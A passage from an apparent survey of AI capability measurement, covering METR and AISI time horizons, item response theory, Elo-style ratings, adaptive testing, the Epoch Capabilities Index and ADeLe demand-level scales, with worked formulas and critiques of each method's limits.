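Leaving out failed human attempts, by contrast, can make horizons too low. Suppose one person finishes a task in two hours, another finishes in three, and a third gives up after eight. METR's rule excludes the third person and puts the length at about two and a half hours, although the task would evidently take some professionals far longer. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28–47%. Nobody has combined all these corrections into one agreed figure, so it's unclear whether the published horizons are too high or too low overall.

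The shape of the curve also means that a few failures on very short tasks can make a strong model look better at long ones. The formula predicts almost certain success on such short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success counts heavily against that curve, so fitting produces a flatter one. For a strong model, the flatter curve makes the 80% horizon too short and the 50% horizon too long. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as solved by Opus 4.6, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

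This can happen because the suite has so few long tasks to determine the curve at that end. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate, then about 14 and a half hours, to something like 8 or 20. METR corrected a statistical mistake in early March, and its estimate is now 12 hours. Leaving out the small public part of the suite lowers the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

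The choice of tasks affects the estimates for weaker models as well. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and that of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, mainly because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones.

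### The trend in cyber tasks

AISI applies the same method to its narrow cyber tasks but focuses on the 80% horizon. It has timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. It found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the ones in the suite.

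In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by nearly three and the second by nearly six. Leaving out each model in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the faster estimate did not depend on any one model. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend.

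AISI could not say how far above, because the two models almost never failed its six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which takes 12 hours. If a model never fails, a tester can't find the task length at which it would start to fail. AISI kept the token limit partly because success rates without it were too high to calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable, but it also understates what each can do, so these horizons are a poor guide to what an attacker with a larger token budget could achieve.

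AISI prefers human timings to other ways of grading difficulty because it considers them more objective. That advantage is weakest for its longest tasks, which have only a few human timings in total.

### Longer tasks and tasks of judgement

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks with far longer estimated human times and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would grow tenfold in a year.

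A working week is more than twice the 16 hours at which the old suite became unreliable, so the new result depends on the added tasks and on how well METR knows how long they take people. The upward trend is much less doubtful, because models had nearly exhausted the old suite by the spring and have since completed longer tasks.

Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason, based on Newsroom America's account, is that developers can train models by trial and error on code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but this is harder where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. The gap may be large in everyday work, since *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026)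 puts 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart at 33 to 41 times those in OpenAI's and Google's internal data.

A person can score an argument quickly. If a model does this badly but can finish programming tasks that take a person a week, task length does not predict that weakness.

### Whether time is difficulty

Some work takes a long time only because there is a lot of it. METR excludes the most obvious cases with a rule about what counts as one task. It counts solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each take one problem and finish within the hour. Searching ten million words for a few facts can be divided up in the same way, so it doesn't count as one long task either. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers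 what they have already tried.

The rule doesn't remove all long but routine work. For example, an online form might have 300 easy pages, each of which opens only when the previous one is complete. Several people couldn't divide the work, and it might take all day. Completing the form would be evidence that an AI system can keep steady attention over many steps, which is worth knowing, but not that it has the skill an eight-hour programming task demands.

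Other tasks are quick but hard. A specialist may find the flaw in a proof in ten minutes because of twenty years of study, but the measured time doesn't include those years. Human time therefore measures the effort of someone already qualified to do the task, not how rare the qualification is. AISI's labels, which are based on years of experience, are meant to capture something closer to that rarity.

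Timing only the people who succeed can hide difficulty too. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad have four and a half hours for three problems, so no successful solution takes longer than that. The 2025 problems that Evan Chen rated 5 and 50 would both count as tasks of a few hours at most, although far fewer contestants solved the one rated 50. METR uses an expert's estimate when too few people succeed, which helps with extreme cases like this but replaces a measurement with the kind of judgement that timing was supposed to avoid.

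How much these objections matter in practice depends on whether AI models fail more often on longer tasks, as they do on METR's suite. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the successes and failures of 26 AI models to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks was for them, then compared these estimates with the human times. Human time was a good predictor of difficulty overall, but between about 2 and 30 minutes it made almost no difference, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes was scarcely harder for the models than one that takes 3.

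Equal steps on METR's chart do not always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found it much easier to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. A model whose horizon rises from 4 minutes to 15 may have improved very little.

Outside software, the link between human time and AI success can be weak across the whole range of task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time was a poor guide to AI success on video-understanding tasks, and a later study with a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant work. A tester could still time people on such tasks and calculate a horizon, but it would be little help in predicting which tasks a model can do.

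Nguyen and Fithian also warn that there may be another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, among tasks longer than the 30 hours their data cover. If there is a flat stretch between 30 and 100 hours, a small improvement could more than triple a model's horizon.

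## Levels estimated from who solves what

Testers can also estimate how hard problems are from a table of results alone, without asking an expert or timing anyone. The table has a row for each system, a column for each problem, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for solved or not solved. The Stanford AIMS Lab calls this table the response matrix in its textbook on AI measurement.

The simplest measure of a problem's difficulty is the share of systems that fail it. This works well enough if every system has tried every problem, but it can mislead when results are missing. If only strong systems have tried one problem, only weak systems have tried another, and half of each group succeeded, the failure rates are equal even though the first problem is clearly harder. Missing results also distort the ranking of systems. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated tests in four domains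 and found that plain averages rank systems badly when many results are missing and the problems vary widely in difficulty.

Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, deals with the gaps by placing systems and problems on a single scale.

### The Rasch model

The simplest form of IRT is the Rasch model, in which the chance P that a system solves a problem is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

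where θ is the system's ability and b is the problem's difficulty. Only the difference between them matters. A system with an ability of 1 has these chances:

| Difficulty of problem | θ − b | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −1 | 27% |

In the Rasch model, a problem's difficulty is the ability at which a system has an even chance of solving it. METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape as the Rasch curve, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, whereas the Rasch model estimates difficulty entirely from which systems solved which problems.

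This formula predicts AI results fairly well for something so simple. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) describes a Rasch formula fitted to answers from 183 LLMs to over 78,000 questions and tested on held-out answers. Given one correct and one incorrect answer chosen at random, the formula rated the correct one as more likely to be right about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

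The Rasch model assumes that if one problem is harder than another for one system, it is harder for every system. Graded levels depend on the same assumption. A common extension drops it by giving each problem a *discrimination*, a, which sets how sharply the problem separates weaker systems from stronger ones:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Suppose problem A has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, while problem B has a difficulty of 1.5 and a discrimination of 0.5:

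| Ability of system | Chance on A | Chance on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 44% |
| 2 | 88% | 56% |

Problem B has the higher difficulty, but the weakest system is more than twice as likely to solve B as A. No split of these two problems into an "easier" and a "harder" level is correct for all three systems.

Discrimination also changes how much each success counts. A success on A is stronger evidence of ability than a success on B. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations assume about capability, points out that two systems with equal accuracy can therefore receive different ability estimates. The effect on rankings can be small. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) fitted both formulas to 166 runs of AI coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The version with discrimination fitted the results better, but the two sets of ability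 estimates correlated at 0.995.

A fuller version adds a floor c and a ceiling d:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The floor allows for guessing and is about 0.25 for a question with four options. The ceiling allows for problems that even the best systems sometimes get wrong.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

The tester starts out knowing neither the abilities nor the difficulties, and each seems to require the other. A computer can find both by repeated adjustment. For the Rasch model, the steps are roughly these:

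1. Set every ability and every difficulty to zero.
2. Use the formula to predict the chance of success in each cell that has a result.
3. Raise the ability of any system that solved more problems than predicted, and lower it for any that solved fewer. Raise the difficulty of any problem that defeated more systems than predicted, and lower it for any that defeated fewer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predicted totals match the real ones.
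5. Choose a zero point, for example by making the average ability zero.

The last step is necessary because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predictions. The table can have empty cells as long as the sets of problems given to different systems overlap enough to connect it.

Difficulty is harder to estimate for problems that every system solves or that none does. Raising the estimated difficulty of an unsolved problem always makes the predictions slightly better, so the estimate can rise without limit. Bulut's data include 27 unsolved tasks out of 500.

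### Attempts as matches

Chess ratings do a similar job one result at a time. Under the Elo system, each player has a rating, and the gap between two ratings predicts the result of a game. To rate problems, testers treat each attempt as a match between the solver and the problem. The solver's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_problem − R_solver) / 400))

The Elo formula is the Rasch curve in different units, with about 174 Elo points to one unit of ability. After each attempt, the solver's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, E is the predicted chance of success, and K sets how fast ratings move. The problem's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. For example, a solver rated 1600 has a 24% chance of solving a problem rated 1800. If the solver succeeds and K is 20, the solver gains about 15 points and the problem loses the same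 number.

The Glicko system also records how uncertain each rating is, so a newcomer's rating changes faster than a well-established one. This suits people who practise and improve between attempts. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues) used a later version, Glicko-2, to rate programming problems and chess puzzles from records of people's attempts on two websites. For school mathematics contests, it used IRT and the share of students who solved each problem.

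The other three of Easy2Hard-Bench's six datasets are existing AI benchmarks, with difficulties estimated from the results of thousands of LLMs. All six have numerical difficulty scores in the same format, which makes the benchmark convenient for studying how models generalise from easy problems to hard ones. But a high score in the chess set means a puzzle is hard for people, while one in the science set means a question is hard for LLMs.

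Ratings can also be used to define mastery, for example as the rating needed to succeed 99% of the time on a hard test case. In an example from *AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the best AI system is rated 2041 and a human expert 2252. Both succeed more than 99% of the time on the easiest of four test cases, but on the hardest, rated 2273, the AI succeeds 17% of the time and the expert 47%. A system would need a rating of 3071 to reach 99% on that case. This is a demanding standard of reliability, but the rating doesn't measure parts of the skill that the test cases leave out.

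In *EIP*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a method, also known as RankLLM, that needs no curve. It repeatedly divides each question's score equally among the models that solved it, and each model's score equally among the questions it failed, until the scores settle. A model scores highly by solving questions that other strong models fail.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to 30 models and 35,550 questions. Its difficulty ratings agreed with the consensus of human volunteers 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for two standard IRT models. The IRT figures are puzzling because the Rasch model, given a complete table, must rank problems in the same order as their failure rates, and a "simple rank" baseline that presumably uses failure rates reached 63%. Part of the gap may therefore come from how the IRT models were set up.

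Lucky guesses can also raise a model's rank, because several of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and the method doesn't correct for guessing. It ranked Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model with 20% accuracy, above another model with 30%, because Qwen had solved 5.5% of the hard questions and the other model had solved only 2.4%.

### Choosing the next problem

Once testers know the difficulties, they don't have to give every system the whole test. In *adaptive testing*, each result determines the next problem. *Fluid language model benchmarking* (Hofmann, 2025) describes a version from the research institute Ai2. It starts with a problem of average difficulty. After each answer, it estimates the model's ability and picks the problem most informative at that ability, and it stops after a set number of problems.

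"Informative" has an exact meaning here. For a problem with discrimination a and success chance P, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the information as

I = a²P(1 − P)

A problem gives the most information about a model's ability when P, the model's chance of solving it, is one half. With a discrimination of 1, such a problem provides 0.25 units of information, while one the model would solve 95% of the time provides less than 0.05. The standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one over the square root of the total information, so it is about 0.4 after 25 of these 0.25-unit problems and about 0.2 after 100.

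Hofmann reports that on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Fluid Benchmarking used one-fiftieth as many questions as standard methods. Its results still varied less from step to step during a model's training and better predicted performance on other tests of the same ability. It also selected 99% fewer questions with wrong answer keys, because such questions tend to distinguish poorly between stronger and weaker models. Bulut found that ability estimates from 25 adaptively chosen software tasks had a correlation of 0.98 with estimates from all 500.

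These savings are useful for ranking systems, but they make it harder to tell what a system can do. An adaptive test skips most of the easy problems on the assumption that a system that solves hard ones would solve those too. If a model does worse on medium-length sums than on longer ones, as many did in Yan and colleagues' study, an adaptive test could miss the dip and report a single high ability. The share of problems solved is not a useful score either, because a good adaptive test keeps it near 50% for every system.

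### Gaps at the top of well-known benchmarks

IRT can also show whether a benchmark is hard enough for the systems it tests. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a neural network called PSN-IRT to estimate the difficulty, discrimination, floor and ceiling of 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. On held-back results, the network predicted 80% of successes and failures correctly, compared with 72% or less for conventional ways of fitting the same formula.

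Few of the questions had a difficulty above 1, while the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3. If discrimination is 1 and guessing has no effect, a model with an ability of 3 solves a problem of difficulty 1 about 88% of the time. Even the hardest questions therefore distinguished poorly between the best models, which are weak by the standards of late 2026.

The estimates for individual questions deserve less trust. Only 12 models took the test, four of them deliberately weak. Twelve models can produce only 4,096 patterns of success and failure on a question, so on average ten questions share each pattern. PSN-IRT estimates four properties of each question from those twelve results alone, which isn't enough to determine them. Zhou and colleagues found that their estimates were fairly stable when they used only some of the questions, but that check doesn't show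 what would happen with different models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Overview* of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) describes how the same mathematics can combine 41 whole benchmarks. Each benchmark takes the place of a problem, and a model's score on it takes the place of a success or failure. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

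where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which works like discrimination.

Benchmarks can be placed on a common scale when some models have been tested on more than one of them. Suppose an old model scores 60% on an easy benchmark and 5% on a medium one, and a new model scores 70% on the medium one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, the formula puts the medium benchmark about 33 points above the easy one and the new model about 38 points above the old one. It also predicts that the new model would score 98% or 99% on the easy benchmark, on which it was never tested.

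Equal gains on benchmarks with different slopes can represent very different amounts of progress. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% requires a gain of about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

The original version, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. Its capability estimates still accounted for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), even though the fit used no information about task length. *Messier* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to results on individual tasks from a different mix of benchmarks, and its ranking of 74 models was also similar to Epoch AI's.

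The ECI scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says in its *FAQ* that absolute values are meaningless by themselves. A score of 150 means "about as capable as GPT-5", so it is norm-referenced: it compares a system with other systems. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a trade-off for combining so many benchmarks, whereas METR's hours have a meaning outside the test. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) adapts the ECI to individual computer-science research tasks, which brings it closer to describing what systems can do. It defines a task's difficulty as the capability score at which an AI agent passes the task half the time.

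The ECI places the hardest benchmarks least accurately. Ho and colleagues think it somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models had done well on them. When nearly all scores are close to zero, a very hard benchmark and an extremely hard one look much the same.

### Dependence on the systems tested

If the Rasch model were exactly true, the choice of systems would affect only the zero point and the precision of the estimates. But even a shifted zero point can cause confusion. Suppose testers set the average ability to zero and define "expert" problems as those with a difficulty above 2. They then double the number of systems by adding ones that average 2 on this scale. The overall average rises to 1, so they subtract 1 from every ability and difficulty to bring it back to zero. The same problem that was rated 2.5 is now rated 1.5 and no longer counts as expert.

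Fixed reference models, like Epoch AI's two, prevent that shift but not changes in the order of problems. Twenty-digit sums are hard for a model that has to work them out unaided but trivial for one that can run a program. If testers add many models that can run programs to the table, these sums will fall from a high level to a low one. ECI scores can also move slightly when Epoch AI adds new data, even for models whose own results have not changed. Scales that rate what a problem demands avoid this dependence because they need no test-takers.

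The choice of systems matters less when the systems are more varied. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) chose 12 LLMs to range from very weak to very strong and gave each up to 32 attempts at every question. The difficulties were stable when they left out any one model, but removing one model from a varied group is a mild test. When Zhang and colleagues used only proprietary models, the difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.78 with those from all 30 models. A mixture of small, medium and large models reduced extreme errors by 83% compared with groups of similar size.

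### Few systems and many problems

A human exam may have thousands of test-takers and fewer than a hundred problems. AI benchmarks often have it the other way round, which is bad for estimating difficulty. Even if a tester already knows every system's ability, and all of them have an even chance on a problem, the standard error of its difficulty is 1/√(N/4), where N is the number of systems:

| Systems | Standard error of difficulty, at best |
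|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 |

With 12 systems making one attempt each, a tester can't reliably tell apart two problems whose difficulties differ by one unit. In the Rasch example, that is the difference between a 73% and a 50% chance of solving a problem.

Another problem is that many estimation methods assume abilities follow a bell curve, but AI models tend to come in clusters, such as several versions of one model or a group of leading models with nearly equal scores. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They took realistic problems and spreads of ability from six LLM benchmarks, simulated results under three IRT models in a total of 18,000 conditions, and checked whether four estimation methods could recover the values they had put in.

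The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. Methods that could handle the size produced unreliable rankings and estimates for individual problems when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. According to Bulut's summary of the study, estimates for problems were poor with 30 test-takers. Jiang and colleagues recommend that testers simulate results from their fitted statistical model and check whether they can recover its values.

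Bulut followed that advice, simulating leaderboards of about 27 to 54 runs. The estimated abilities correlated at 0.99 with the true ones, and the estimated difficulties at 0.96. These results are better than you would expect from the warning about 30 test-takers, but the simulated abilities followed a bell curve and Bulut estimated only a difficulty for each task, with no discrimination, floor or ceiling. Given how widely the simulated difficulties varied, a correlation of 0.96 also leaves typical errors of around 0.4 units. Estimates with errors of that size can separate easy tasks from hard ones, but many tasks near the boundary between two levels would be placed in the wrong level.

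### More than one ability

Suppose one system solves every programming problem and fails every problem about images, and another does the reverse. If there are equal numbers of each kind, a statistical model that describes each system with a single ability value gives both the same value and wrongly predicts that each will solve about half the problems of each kind. Ho and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real data. Claude models did better than the ECI fit predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

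Going back to a plain average doesn't solve this. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) prove that if an average score contains all the information about a system's ability, the Rasch model, which assumes a single ability, must hold. People who report only an average make the same assumption without stating it.

Multidimensional IRT estimates several abilities for each system and how much each problem draws on each ability. Ai2 has fitted one such model, BenchMIRT, to results from 100 LLMs on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. In many such models, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognising someone by face or by voice. Such compensation is less plausible for a word problem that requires both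 reading and arithmetic, since arithmetic skill doesn't help a system that can't understand the question. Adding abilities also means estimating more numbers from the same few systems.

An agent's ability may also depend on more than its AI model. Bulut separated the model's contribution from that of the *scaffold*, the software that supplies its tools and instructions. Where the data allowed a fair comparison, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14%, and the particular pairing of the two for 5%. With one company's scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, while GPT-4o got one of its worst, 26%.

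### When a wrong answer key looks like difficulty

Wrong answer keys make easy questions look hard, and the Rasch model does not correct for this. If the systems' average ability is about zero and only 5% of them match a wrong key, the model will give the question a difficulty of nearly 3.

The pattern of results can reveal a wrong answer key. Stronger systems succeed more often than weaker ones on a hard question with a correct key, but they often succeed less on a question with a wrong key, because weaker systems are more likely to make the mistake that matches it. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used results from 114 models on seven benchmarks. They fitted each question twice, once with a success rate ceiling of 100% and once with a ceiling of zero, and flagged those for which the zero ceiling fitted better. An AI model that combined the opinions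 of several others judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong keys.

Truong and colleagues instead looked for questions that models were more likely to get right if they did poorly on other questions. Experts checked the questions flagged in nine benchmarks and found evident flaws in up to 84% of them. Such flaws can greatly change the ranking of models with similar scores. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, are invalid, and correcting the test moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-last place to second place.

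These checks work only if some systems can solve the problem. If every system fails, the results look the same whether the problem is too hard or the answer key is wrong. Every system is most likely to fail at the top level, so someone still has to check the answer key for those problems by hand.

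## Levels defined by what a problem demands

Difficulty estimated from test results doesn't show what makes a problem hard. If most systems fail a question about a patient's drug dose, the cause could be the pharmacology, the arithmetic or the length of the case notes. Testers can look for the cause by reading the problem and rating how much of each ability it requires. The rating for each ability is the problem's *demand level* for that ability, and it doesn't depend on who has taken the test.

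The most developed method of this kind is ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels). Researchers from Cambridge, Microsoft, the Universitat Politècnica de València and elsewhere published it in the 2026 *Nature* paper *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. ADeLe puts problems and AI systems on the same scales, so testers can compare the abilities a problem requires with those a system has.

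### Rating problems on 18 scales

ADeLe has 18 rubrics. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences. The last two cover features that make a problem harder without calling for more skill. Each rubric describes levels from 0, where the problem doesn't need the ability, to 5+, with three example problems per level. For example, in a puzzle used by psychologists, the solver must predict where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. The puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

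GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 problems from 20 benchmarks, giving 289,944 ratings. To check its work, five people rated a small sample, discussed their differences and agreed on a level for each rating. The developers measured agreement with an index called r_WG:

r_WG = 1 − s² / σ²

Here s² is the variance of the raters' levels for a problem, and σ² is the variance expected if they chose levels at random. Researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. The five people averaged 0.83 among themselves, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 against their agreed levels.

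These figures are less impressive than they look, because two raters who always differed by exactly one level on a six-level scale would still get 0.83 by the usual formula. The ratings can therefore separate level 1 problems from level 4, but they are much less reliable at separating level 3 from level 4. Some disagreements were large. For example, people gave a question about the results of fertilisation a 0 for knowledge of applied science, while GPT-4o gave it a 4.

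### From ratings to an ability

To measure one ability of one system, ADeLe's developers plot how often the system succeeds at each demand level. For Llama-3.1-405B, a Meta model, and knowledge of natural science, the steps are these:

1. Keep only the problems that demand at least as much natural-science knowledge as anything else. This leaves 3,785 of the 16,108.
2. Calculate the model's success rate at each level of natural-science demand.
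3. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to those rates.
4. Find the level at which the curve passes 50%. For this model it is 4.3, which is its ability.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions ADeLe* gives a rule of thumb for reading ability scores. A model that scores 4.3 on an ability can be expected to succeed half the time on problems that demand exactly 4.3 of that ability and no more than 4.3 of any other. It won't necessarily solve everything up to level 4.

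The model's plain score on the same 3,785 problems was 62%. If a tester included each of the 699 level 5 problems 500 times, those problems would make up over 99% of the set, and the score would fall almost to the model's success rate at level 5, which is below 40%. The model's ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level wouldn't have changed. A reader who saw only the scores might think the model had got much worse at science.

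This example uses copies, which behave exactly like the originals. If a tester added new level 5 problems that were harder than the old ones, the success rate at level 5 would fall, and so would the ability. Ability is therefore independent of the mix of problems only if problems with the same rating are about equally hard. The developers did a more realistic check by removing most of the problems whose ratings closely resembled those of others. The remaining 6,179 problems gave nearly the same abilities for all 15 models tested, but they came from the same benchmarks as the removed ones.

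The scales have no upper limit, but the problem set has few good problems at level 5 or above, and OpenAI's o1 solved many of them. Estimates of ability above 5 therefore come from extending the curve of success against difficulty past the data, assuming that success falls to zero by level 20. Today's models are far stronger than o1, so measuring them would require harder problems. The developers propose a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10.

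### Predicting success on new problems

If demand levels capture what makes problems hard, they should help predict which new problems a system will solve. ADeLe's developers trained a separate predictor for each of the 15 models, using each problem's 18 ratings and a measure of how easy its answer is to guess. For comparison, they trained another LLM to predict success from the text of the problem. The table shows how often each predictor ranked a randomly chosen solved problem above a randomly chosen failed one. Random ranking would give 50%.

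| Problems predicted | Using demand ratings | Using the text |
|---|---|---|
| New problems from familiar tasks | 84% | 84% |
| Problems from new tasks | 81% | 79% |
| Problems from new benchmarks | 75% | 69% |

These averages give more weight to stronger models. The demand ratings had no advantage on familiar tasks but worked better on unfamiliar ones. Their predicted chances of success were also realistic on average, typically differing from the actual success rate by about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

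Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account for a general audience, reports "approximately 88% accuracy" in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This probably restates GPT-4o's result on familiar tasks, where the predictor ranked a solved problem above a failed one 88% of the time, which doesn't mean it was right about 88% of problems. GPT-4o solved 71% of the problems, so always predicting success would be right 71% of the time but wouldn't rank any problem above another.

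Predictions worsened most for models trained to reason at length. For o1, the figure fell from 85% on familiar tasks to 71% on new benchmarks. This matters more now than when the study began, because the leading models are now trained this way.

A much simpler method did nearly as well on new benchmarks. The developers asked GPT-4o to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 5, with no rubric, and trained predictors on that one number. These predictors ranked pairs correctly 73% of the time on familiar tasks and 70% on new benchmarks. Since the detailed ratings are only a little better at predicting failure on unfamiliar material, their main benefit there may be that they suggest why a system will fail.

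### Familiarity, volume and guessing

ADeLe rates three features separately because they change how often systems succeed without changing the skill that a problem tests.

*Atypicality* is how unlikely the problem, or one like it, is to have appeared online, in textbooks or in other tests. A system may have memorised the answer to a familiar problem. But GPT-4o can judge only how common a problem looks, so a high rating doesn't rule out contamination. For a question about where the film director Lotte Reiniger lived in 1980–81, people gave an atypicality rating of 3 and GPT-4o gave a 5.

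*Volume* is the amount of work in a problem, based on the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need. If a tester puts ten simple sums into one problem and requires all ten to be right, the success rate falls because there are more chances to slip, even though no single sum is harder.

*Unguessability* is the chance that a guess will be wrong, so it is 75% for a question with four options. If a system can solve 40% of the questions and guesses the rest, it scores 55% with four options per question and 46% with ten.

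According to the supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, predictors that used only these three ratings ranked pairs correctly 74% of the time on familiar tasks. Much of what makes benchmark problems easy or hard for a model can therefore be predicted without rating the skill that the benchmark is supposed to test. Removing the three ratings from the full predictors lowered their result by only about one percentage point, because the three overlap with the other ratings.

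Demand ratings can also show what changes between an easier level and a harder one. GPQA is a set of expert-level science questions, and GPQA Diamond is its harder subset. According to the ratings, the Diamond questions demand more knowledge but, if anything, slightly less reasoning, so missing knowledge would be the first explanation to consider if a model scored lower on them. OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, has an easy half and a hard half, and the hard half demands more reasoning, with ratings mostly rising from level 3 to level 4. One small DeepSeek model scored 62% on the easy half and 13% on the hard half, which is some evidence of a limit in its reasoning.

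### Levels tied to the world's population

ADeLe's developers wanted a given level to mean that the same share of people could solve the problem, whatever the subject. By their definition, a random group of 1,000 people has a 95% chance of including someone who can solve a level 3 problem, which means about 3 in 1,000 people can solve one. But they wrote the rubrics without data on how many people can solve problems at each level, so a level 4 problem in logic and a level 4 problem in law are not necessarily equally hard.

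Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to supply the data. They use a slightly simpler formula:

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would solve the problem, and B is the factor by which that share shrinks with each level. With B = 10, one person in ten would solve a level 1 problem, one in 1,000 a level 3 problem, and one in 100,000 a level 5 problem.

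Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues had to estimate p. They started with published results from five sources, including two international school surveys (PISA and TIMSS) and a set of reasoning tests called ICAR. They gave an LLM each problem, its success rate and a description of the people who took the test. The LLM estimated the success rate for the whole world, allowing for differences such as age, schooling and language.

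They couldn't compare those estimates with the true values, so they tested the method on a smaller step. They gave LLMs the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger people, and asked for the rate among everyone who had taken the test. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, while the subgroup's own rate was off by about 7. On TIMSS, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points. They also correlated less well with the true rates (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the unadjusted subgroup rates did (0.83), so the LLMs' adjustments made the ranking of problems less accurate.

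Estimating a rate for the whole world is also harder than this check, in which the LLM estimated the rate for a group of test-takers that included the subgroup. The world includes billions of people unlike any of those test-takers, many with little schooling. The top levels are especially hard to confirm, because finding even a few people who can solve a one-in-100,000 problem would require testing hundreds of thousands.

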